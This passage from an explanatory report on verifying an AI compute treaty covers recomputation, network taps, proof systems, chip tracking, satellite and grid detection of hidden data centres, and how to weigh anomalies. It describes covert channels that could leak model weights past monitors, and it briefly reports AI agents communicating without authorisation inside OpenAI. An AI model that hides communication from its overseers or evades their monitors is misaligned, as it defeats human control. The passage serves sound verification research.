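The remedy is for the prover to record whatever affects the rounding. According to Cankaya, these factors are the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the job among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. With this information, Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using software that imitates the original hardware.

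Checks that tolerate small differences leave the prover some freedom in its outputs, which it could use to carry hidden information past the tap. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days, even with a good approximate check in place. They regard exact reproduction as the most important way to prevent such leaks.

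One reader of the overview objected that exact replay would force operators to freeze or re-engineer almost all their software, and that the expense would drive legitimate work away from monitored sites. Cankaya replied that the common systems for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, which is also harder to monitor with the taps. Chips in a training run exchange far more data than chips that serve a chatbot, and each training step depends on all the earlier ones. To monitor training, a verifier would need either a single perimeter around the whole cluster or a way to sample its internal traffic at very high speed.

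Cankaya would therefore begin with inference and rely on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready. This is a serious limitation for the treaty in the reference case, which is meant to give warning during a training run. Checks on inference could still help indirectly. If recomputation confirms that declared work used nearly all of a site's capacity, little is left for a secret training run. If the declared work accounts for only half of what the chips could have done, the operator has to show that the remaining capacity was idle.

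A verifier could also test what the machines hold in memory by requesting random pieces of data that the prover says are there and timing the replies, since fetching the data from another machine takes longer. It could also have the operator fill the memory with random numbers, then check samples itself to confirm that nothing else was left. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives.

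### How many records to check

Rerunning every job would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Let f be the fraction of records that are illicit and n the number of records in the sample. One random record is legitimate with probability 1 - f, and all n are legitimate with probability (1 - f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one illicit record is therefore

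1 - (1 - f)^n.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are illicit, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 - 0.999^3000).

| Records sampled | If 1% are illicit | If 0.1% are illicit | If 0.01% are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, which makes sampling attractive for very large sites. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. A sample of 3,000 works as well there as in a fleet a thousandth of the size. But in the larger fleet, 0.1 per cent of requests is 17 million a day. If only one request in a million were illicit, that would still be 17,000 a day, and the same sample would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

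Repeated audits help catch a continuing violation. A daily sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of catching a 0.1 per cent violation on any one day, but a 99.99 per cent chance over 30 days.

The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every illicit record they draw. If they recognised only half of them, the 3,000 samples would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding instead of 95. Recognition should be reliable when the rule is a list of approved models. It will be less reliable when software has to determine whether a conversation was part of a forbidden project, and such software will also raise false alarms.

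A given fraction of the records also doesn't correspond to the same fraction of the computing. A training run might occupy thousands of chips for weeks while sending little across the monitored link until the finished model leaves the building. Taps at the edge of a data centre make it hard to get the results of secret computing out without leaving a record, but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, the taps don't directly prevent the computing itself.

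### Complete records and the work of inspectors

The most important assumption is that the records are complete. The verifier samples from the hashes it has received, so it can never sample a computation that left no hash. If 10 per cent of a site's traffic bypassed the taps, auditors could rerun every recorded computation and find nothing wrong. The same could happen if the state had a site that it never declared.

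Whether monitoring covers everything inside a declared site depends mainly on physical security. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters and the devices they touch, the cables to the taps, and any radio or sound signals that could carry data out. Inspectors would also randomly check the optical parts, sensors and seals. They would distrust any chip that their own country had not made, even after examining it.

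An inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so much of the job would be comparing the chips with the declared inventory and checking that nobody had moved a cable or replaced a device. Baker and colleagues add two practices from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would visit during construction to confirm that the building matches its plans and has no concealed rooms, and cameras that reveal tampering would watch the equipment between visits. Staff from the host country would accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear arms control, partly because the host would worry about spying.

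Cankaya thinks these defences can work without being perfect, because a state has to escape detection every time to keep its cheating secret. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The argument is sound, but it depends on other governments imposing that penalty. It is also weaker if genuine malfunctions cause so many alarms that the prover can plausibly explain away one caused by cheating.

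### What engineers have built so far

Other industries already use many of the components. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record the traffic on its trading network. In AI verification, the components would also have to work against an opponent that has the resources of a major government and owns the building where they are installed.

Cankaya and colleagues, some of whom work at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, have designed a gateway that would handle all traffic into and out of a data centre. The gateway would hash the data, overwrite the parts of each message that could hide a signal, and send the messages on at fixed times. Some of the overwritten fields need random values, and neither government can be allowed to choose them. Each government therefore commits to a number before learning the other's. Both then reveal their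 numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither government can steer the result.

The gateway exists as a specification and a simulation in Python. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. The gap is probably less worrying than it looks, because other researchers have built hardware that rewrites messages at 100 gigabits a second. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device within a few months, but the security of the complete arrangement would still need testing.

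Confidential computing is further along. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. He thinks developers and regulators could now use this approach at scale for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not plan for attacks by the United States or China.

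Two pilot projects are under way to combine such parts into working systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and combining the taps with DiFR, a method that checks a model's outputs while allowing for small numerical differences. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe memory verifiably.

The other pilot concentrates on attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for its normal work. The verification equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. The institute will organise the attacks, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The institute and Lucid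 agreed to settle the publication rules before testing starts, so that failures are published too.

The targets include detecting when someone moves the chips without permission, and estimating computing from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be a useful result on 16 chips, but whether it would be accurate enough for a large data centre depends on the kind of error. Random errors tend to cancel out across thousands of servers, but if the method underestimates every server by 10 per cent, the total will also be 10 per cent too low. At a site of 100,000 H100s, an error of that size would create the three-day problem described above.

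Lucid Computing says that its project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites a review by Amodo of progress across the field, which found that the algorithms had advanced well but rated the security of the recomputing servers, the installation of taps and the physical audits as not on track. Independent attacks on recomputation systems had not begun. Without such attacks, it is hard to know how much to trust a clean result, because the systems have been tested only by their designers.

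### Zero-knowledge proofs

The sealed facility is awkward because the verifier's computers have to handle the prover's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a stated computation gave a stated result, without seeing the private inputs. A company could use one to show that an answer came from the model whose hash the verifier already holds, without revealing the weights.

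To make such a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges, which a prover with false values would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds of challenge and reply, because each round halves the problem. The verifier can therefore often check the proof in seconds or less, and the prover does nearly all the computing.

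Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the difference for several published systems. For one layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights), proving took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. For one step of a light form of additional training, it took about 5,000 to 11,000 times as long. If the 5,000-fold figure held for the 100-day run in the earlier example, proving every step as it happened would need about 145 million H100s.

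Sampling makes proofs far more practical for inference. zkLLM, one of the systems in the comparison, takes a little over 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to its developers. From this, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. The largest models would need more computing per proof, perhaps ten times as much for a model 100 times the size.

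Proofs are also getting faster to produce. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that produces proofs for 53 tokens (fragments of text) a second on one H100 for a 31-billion-parameter model. If that figure is right, the system is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, and its model is more than twice the size of zkLLM's, although the two systems ran on different chips and proved somewhat different tasks.

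Proofs would still have limits even if they took less computing to produce. Most existing proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the computation proved may differ slightly from the one that ran. A valid proof also covers only the computation that the prover submitted, not what the same chips did for the rest of the day, so verifiers would still need taps, sensors and inspectors.

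### What a successful check would prove

Suppose that, over several months, every challenged record matches its hash, the reruns reproduce the recorded outputs, and the declared computing leaves no large share of the measured power unexplained. The verifier can then state, with a known level of confidence, which computations ran in the building, on which chips and when. If the rule is that only approved models may run there, the verifier can judge whether the state complied at that site.

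Recomputation would not reveal the purpose of the computations. The records might show that an approved model spent a week searching for flaws in the software that controls electricity grids. A power company that wanted to repair its systems could have sent those requests, and so could a military unit preparing to attack someone else's grid. Recomputation would reproduce the model's answers exactly in both cases.

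## Finding computing that a state has not declared

To establish completeness, a verifier has to show that no undeclared data centres exist. This is harder than showing that the declarations are accurate, because the checks used at declared sites, such as rerunning a computation and comparing the results, work only if the verifier knows that the site exists.

A search that finds nothing lowers the estimated chance that a hidden site exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden site. If its methods would find such a site nine times in ten and they find nothing, the chance drops to about 2 per cent, which is 0.2 × 0.1 divided by (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8). If they would find it only three times in ten, the chance drops to about 15 per cent. Most arguments about whether a declaration is complete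 are about this detection rate, which varies greatly with the size of the site.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a country should have with the material they can find, and a treaty body could do the same with chips. It would take a country's initial stock, add the chips made or imported, subtract those exported or scrapped, and compare the result with a physical count. Any shortfall would put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though it would not show where the missing chips were.

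The accounts for new chips should be fairly reliable because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. If the accounts for new chips stay accurate, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

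A search for undeclared computing would start without knowing who owns many of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest belonged to unspecified Chinese owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the untraced chips to on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, since a million H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days.

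Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips to the buildings that housed them. Its ownership figures rely heavily on reported sales, and Epoch AI explains that a manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before the final customer has them. A treaty body that could demand invoices and customs records would do much better than researchers working from public documents, but an error of 5 per cent in a total of 20.2 million would still be about a million chips.

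Smuggling provides some evidence of how well chips can be tracked. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's total compute.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One method started with indictments and press investigations into chips that left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the amount each probably sold. The medians were reasonably close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but both estimates had wide ranges because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent.

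Chip accounts can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't show whether the chips went to China, were in a warehouse or were at a site that Nvidia had missed. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

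Export controls are a harder test than a treaty would be, because China did not agree to them and Chinese law does not forbid selling smuggled chips. Under a treaty, China would have to declare these chips too. A government that meant to cheat would have an obvious reason to leave them out, since American sales records don't show where they ended up.

### What satellites can see

A large AI data centre is easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI identifies such sites by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A warehouse may have an equally large roof, but it usually has only lorries and loading areas around it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains. Images taken over months or years also show construction, which can warn a verifier before any training starts. In case studies of data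 centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced. A verifier can use such images to estimate a site's capacity roughly, but not to identify the chips inside.

The Federation's study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size fits in a building of only about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside it. That combination is unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

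The table combines their descriptions with training times calculated on the same assumptions as the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
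| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 79 years |

Whether satellites can detect enough undeclared computing therefore depends on the treaty's limit. If a treaty forbids undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, missing a site with 1,000 chips could be acceptable. But the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and a state could use the same site to break that limit every month.

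The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four is also a very small sample, and a program that found half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish how small a site is detectable, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But recognising data centres in a prepared sample is easier than searching a whole country, where the program might also flag many buildings that aren't data centres.

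Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that researchers have barely studied what a determined state could conceal. Public maps are incomplete even where nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

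#### Under the sea

Some analysts have worried that a state might avoid detection by satellite by putting its chips under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Existing submarine cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts it would need, and seawater would provide the cooling. Repairs would be much harder, because technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule to reconnect a cable. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. The state would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time.

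Satellites would probably not detect the warmed water above a working seabed site unless the sea was shallow and calm. They would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is less likely to hide computing on the seabed than underground or in a site disguised as another kind of industry, but they don't rule it out.

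### Training across many small sites

A developer might instead avoid building a large site. In distributed training, several sites each hold a full copy of the model and train it separately for a number of steps. They then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue. Ordinary broadband can carry these exchanges. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and adding sites generally increases the waste.

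Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who keeps every site below the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second, and has up to about two years. In the simulation, passing 10^24 FLOP takes two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, passing 10^25 takes 34 sites and $31 million, and passing 10^26 takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

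The largest run would also use its computing inefficiently. No small group of sites can hold a very large model, so the developer has to keep training a smaller one well past the point of diminishing returns. According to the simulation, the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model that an efficient data centre could match with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a treaty with a very low limit, but a much smaller problem for one that covers only the largest runs.

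These numbers involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run that used this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the MIRI limit. Several of the simulation's formulas come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and Rahman applies them to up to 250 times that number. Rahman considers it a robust finding that developers could exceed the proposed thresholds this way, but regards the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain. Some assumptions also favour the developer, including ample training text and two years in which nobody discovers the project.

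Rahman judges that slower connections would not stop such a project, and that watching internet traffic would probably fail because the volumes are modest and encryption hides the content. Tracking chips is more promising, because a distributed run wastes computing and so needs more chips in total than a run in one building. A registry covering most of the world's chips would make them hard to obtain. Limits on memory would also help, because memory restricts the size of the model a site can hold.

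Future chips could also include a feature for verifying their location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. If thousands of chips stopped replying, the authorities would have reason to investigate. The method works only on chips that have the feature, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to sign replies from another location.

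### Electricity records and random inspections

Power use can narrow the search even for small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes. A house using that much power would be conspicuous, so the search can concentrate on businesses. Only 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

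The pattern of electricity use narrows the search further. Most businesses use much less at night, while a training run draws power steadily around the clock. Parshall found such a steady load in fewer than 1 per cent of a measured sample of buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts. A training site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

Utilities can also detect electricity use that customers' meters do not record. The electricity entering a local line should equal metered use plus losses in the wires, so an unexplained remainder suggests a hidden user. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were around 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip site. The provincial utility compared readings from different points on its network to locate the growers'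 sites, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

A training site is harder to find if it is inside a larger business and shares its electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much electricity as the chips to keep them from being noticed. About 235,000 American sites use enough to hide 16 chips. Only around fifty could hide 20,000 chips at a single site, and these are industrial plants, such as refineries and steel mills, which governments already document closely.

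Inspectors could visit possible hosts at random. If there are N of them, k contain hidden chips and inspectors visit n, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 - (1 - n/N)^k.

Parshall estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each. If there are 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would have to visit 2.3 per cent of them, or about 5,300, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these sites. Over a two-year run, that is 2,650 visits a year. Rahman's simulation of a run the same size needed far more sites, 4,706, mainly because it assumed connections a tenth as fast. With that many sites, about 75 visits a year would give the same chance.

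Smaller violations are harder to catch. A 10^25 FLOP run would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. With the two sites that Rahman's simulation requires for 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 91,000 visits. Across Parshall's scenarios, which start at 10^25 FLOP, the number ranges from 10 to about 53,000 a year. Many of those scenarios require no more visits than the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out annually. All the visit estimates assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips.

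The findings apply less well to a treaty between rivals, because Parshall considers private evaders in a country whose government trusts its own grid readings. A cheating state might own the electricity company and could change the readings before the treaty body received them. A verifier would need its own tamper-protected meters at enough points on the rival's grid to notice when the totals did not add up. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

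The inspections would also be politically difficult. The test-ban dispute of 1963 was over a handful of visits a year, while even the easier scenarios here would send foreign inspectors into hundreds of offices and factories. Grid monitoring looks much more useful to a government policing its own companies. A treaty would need such policing too, since each state would have to make sure that private firms on its territory obeyed.

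### Intelligence, whistleblowers and the Soviet biological weapons programme

People can reveal a site that leaves no distinctive physical trace. A government might recruit an official, intercept a message or follow a payment, and an engineer might decide to talk. Splitting a project into small sites means fewer people at each one but more sites to maintain. Parshall estimates that every 16-chip installation needs about one hands-on repair a year. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice unusual equipment.

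A government can sometimes keep a large project secret for many years. If 500 people knew about a project and each had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of staying secret for five years (0.999^2500). Yet the Soviet Union kept a far larger secret for much longer. The calculation depends on a guess about how likely each person is to talk, and it holds only if they decide independently. A government can make leaks less likely by recruiting loyal staff, restricting their travel, telling most of them very little and threatening their families.

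The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1973 and 1974, they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines for civilian use. Some of its institutes did produce them, but others worked in secret on agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox, alongside separate laboratories run by the military. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had more than 30,000 staff at its peak.

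Western governments were suspicious early on. In the 1970s, American satellites photographed buildings that analysts thought might be weapons plants, but the images could not establish what was happening inside. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. When the US government raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does spread through meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible for years.

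The decisive evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme much larger and more advanced than Western agencies had believed. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any offensive work, but the visitors left convinced that it had taken place. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Alibek, who had been more senior than Pasechnik, moved to the United States and gave his own account.

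An American-led team was also able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992. It worked out where the victims had been on one day in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. Animals had died further along the same line. This was strong evidence that anthrax had escaped through the air, but the team obtained it 13 years after the outbreak, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

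Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Even if it employed only 15,000 people on average, that is one senior defector in 225,000 person-years. This estimate is crude, because many employees knew little about the weapons work and few could leave the country, but it suggests that a government can keep each person's yearly chance of leaking hundreds of times lower than one in 1,000.

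The Soviet case shows how civilian work can hide a weapons programme. Satellites had found some of the right buildings, but a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can look much like one that grows them for a weapon. A company's ordinary data centre could similarly conceal a government AI project. In other respects, hidden computing should be easier to find. A state can grow all the bacteria it needs from a small sample that never appears in sales records, but it has to obtain every chip it uses, and a large number of chips needs a steady supply of electricity. The Soviet programme also faced no inspections until 1991, so its record is better evidence of what suspicion and espionage can achieve on their own than of how well a treaty with chip accounts and regular visits would work.

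### Whether a hidden project could keep pace

*AI 2040: Plan A* argues that a verifier may not need to find every chip if the ones it misses are too few to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can audit.

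Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives its main estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and other methods. He also reports that if either country hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of its compute and used it to develop a dangerous military AI, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

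The tracing estimate is much more optimistic than the public record. Governments could demand documents that Epoch AI never saw, so 98.5 per cent might be achievable for most countries. China is a harder case. If smuggled chips make up a third of its compute, a verifier that located every legal chip would still have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 per cent overall. The smuggled share may fall as China acquires newer chips, but the verifier could still miss no more than 1.5 per cent of the total.

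The claim about speed depends on the gap in computing. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research and development, so the open projects together have 200 times as much compute as the covert one. If both sides used the same methods, the covert project would fall further behind every year.

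But better methods reduce the compute that a given model needs, and the covert project could use any method it learned. To reproduce, in the same time, a training run that had used 200 times its own compute, it would have to wait until methods became 200 times as efficient. This would take about five years if efficiency tripled every year, or 13 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a strict treaty. This rough calculation ignores better hardware and the option of training for longer, which would both shorten the wait. The estimate of more than a decade therefore looks reasonable only if the treaty slows research considerably, and the AI Futures Project does include measures to slow it.

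A hidden project that cannot keep pace with the open projects could still become dangerous. In the scenario, the open projects hold their AI at the level of the most capable humans from the mid-2030s until about 2040 while researchers work on safety. Because the open projects would not be advancing during that pause, a hidden project might overtake them with far less compute. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter adds that governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any private group.

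How quickly a hidden project is detected matters as much as how quickly it progresses. If the project needs 13 years and chip accounts or informants expose it within five, the other government has time to respond. The warning would come too late if it took 15 years for a well-placed insider to defect, as it did with Biopreparat.

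## When an anomaly counts as a violation

Most findings from these monitoring methods will be anomalies, which are unexplained observations that do not match a declaration. For example, a hash fails to match, or a building draws more power than its declared chips should need. Before a government treats an anomaly as a violation and holds the other state to account, it has to make five separate judgements, each of which can have an innocent answer.

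Verifiers have to decide whether an anomaly reflects a real change or an equipment fault. Suppose an auditor challenges a stored record and its hash differs from the one the tap sent earlier. Somebody may have altered the record, but a hardware fault that flips a single bit in the file would change the hash just as completely.

Even when a reading is accurate, the activity behind it may not violate the treaty. Developers often have one model write worked solutions that they then use to train another. If a site declared for inference spends a month generating these solutions, the treaty may not settle whether that is a violation. The operator can argue that the site only ran a finished model, while a rival government can argue that it took part in a training run.

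Some breaches are too small to matter. A company might plan a run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP where the threshold is 10^26, repeat several days of work after hardware failures and finish at 1.01 × 10^26. The run would exceed the threshold by 1 per cent, but the model would be no more capable than the one the company planned.

A breach may also be accidental. Software that assigns jobs to chips could move a training job into a hall declared for inference when another hall loses power, without anyone deciding to move it.

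Even a deliberate breach may not be the state's doing. A company might hide a training run from its own government to get ahead of a domestic competitor, or rent chips abroad, which could cast suspicion on the wrong country. AI agents may also be the culprits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents used an internal OpenAI system to communicate without authorisation.

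Treaty drafters can make some of these judgements unnecessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, without mentioning intent. Under the agency's most comprehensive agreements, diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove that anyone was building a bomb. An AI treaty could make it a violation to lose track of a large number of chips, whatever they computed. It could also oblige each government to police its own companies, so that a company's secret training run would put the state in violation even if no official knew about it.

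### How much one flag should change a verdict

Suppose a monitoring system flags a state in 90 per cent of the years in which the state cheats and in 10 per cent of the years in which it is honest. The probability that a flagged state has cheated is not necessarily 90 per cent, because it also depends on how common cheating is (the base rate).

If states cheat in 5 per cent of years, then 50 years out of 1,000 involve cheating, and the system flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest years, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct. If states cheated in half of all years, the system would flag 450 cheating years and 50 honest ones, and 90 per cent of its flags would be correct.

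The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of cheating after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if cheating ÷ chance of a flag if honest)

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, treats the ratio in brackets as the strength of the evidence. Here the ratio is 9. A 5 per cent probability of a violation is odds of 1 to 19. One flag multiplies those odds by 9, giving 9 to 19, or 32 per cent again. A second, independent flag raises them to 81 to 19, or 81 per cent.

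The second flag adds this much only if the two flags don't share a source of error. Suppose analysts estimate computing from power use with a formula based on Nvidia servers, but Chinese sites use servers that need more electricity for each operation. The estimate for every Chinese site will be too high, even if every meter is accurate. A flag at a second site then adds little evidence of cheating. If a second flag follows a false first one 80 per cent of the time and a correct first one 95 per cent of the time, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The probability of cheating rises from 32 to 36 per cent, rather than to 81 per cent.

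Nuclear inspectors look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a state reports, what its own inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports and tips from other governments. A miscalibrated sensor doesn't affect customs records, so agreement between a sensor and a customs record is stronger evidence than agreement between two sensors. Krawec suggests AI counterparts for several of the IAEA's tools. A public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments would be the easiest to create because it needs no state's consent. Confidential hardware inventories would be harder because some authority would need the power to demand them.

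The chance of detecting a violation is by itself a poor measure of a monitoring system's quality, because a system that raised a flag every year would catch every violation. In the 1970s, according to O'Neill, American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify a rule as "high confidence" if they would detect at least 90 per cent of violations. The rating did not account for false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent a year, a state that never cheats has a 65 per cent chance of being flagged at least once within ten years.

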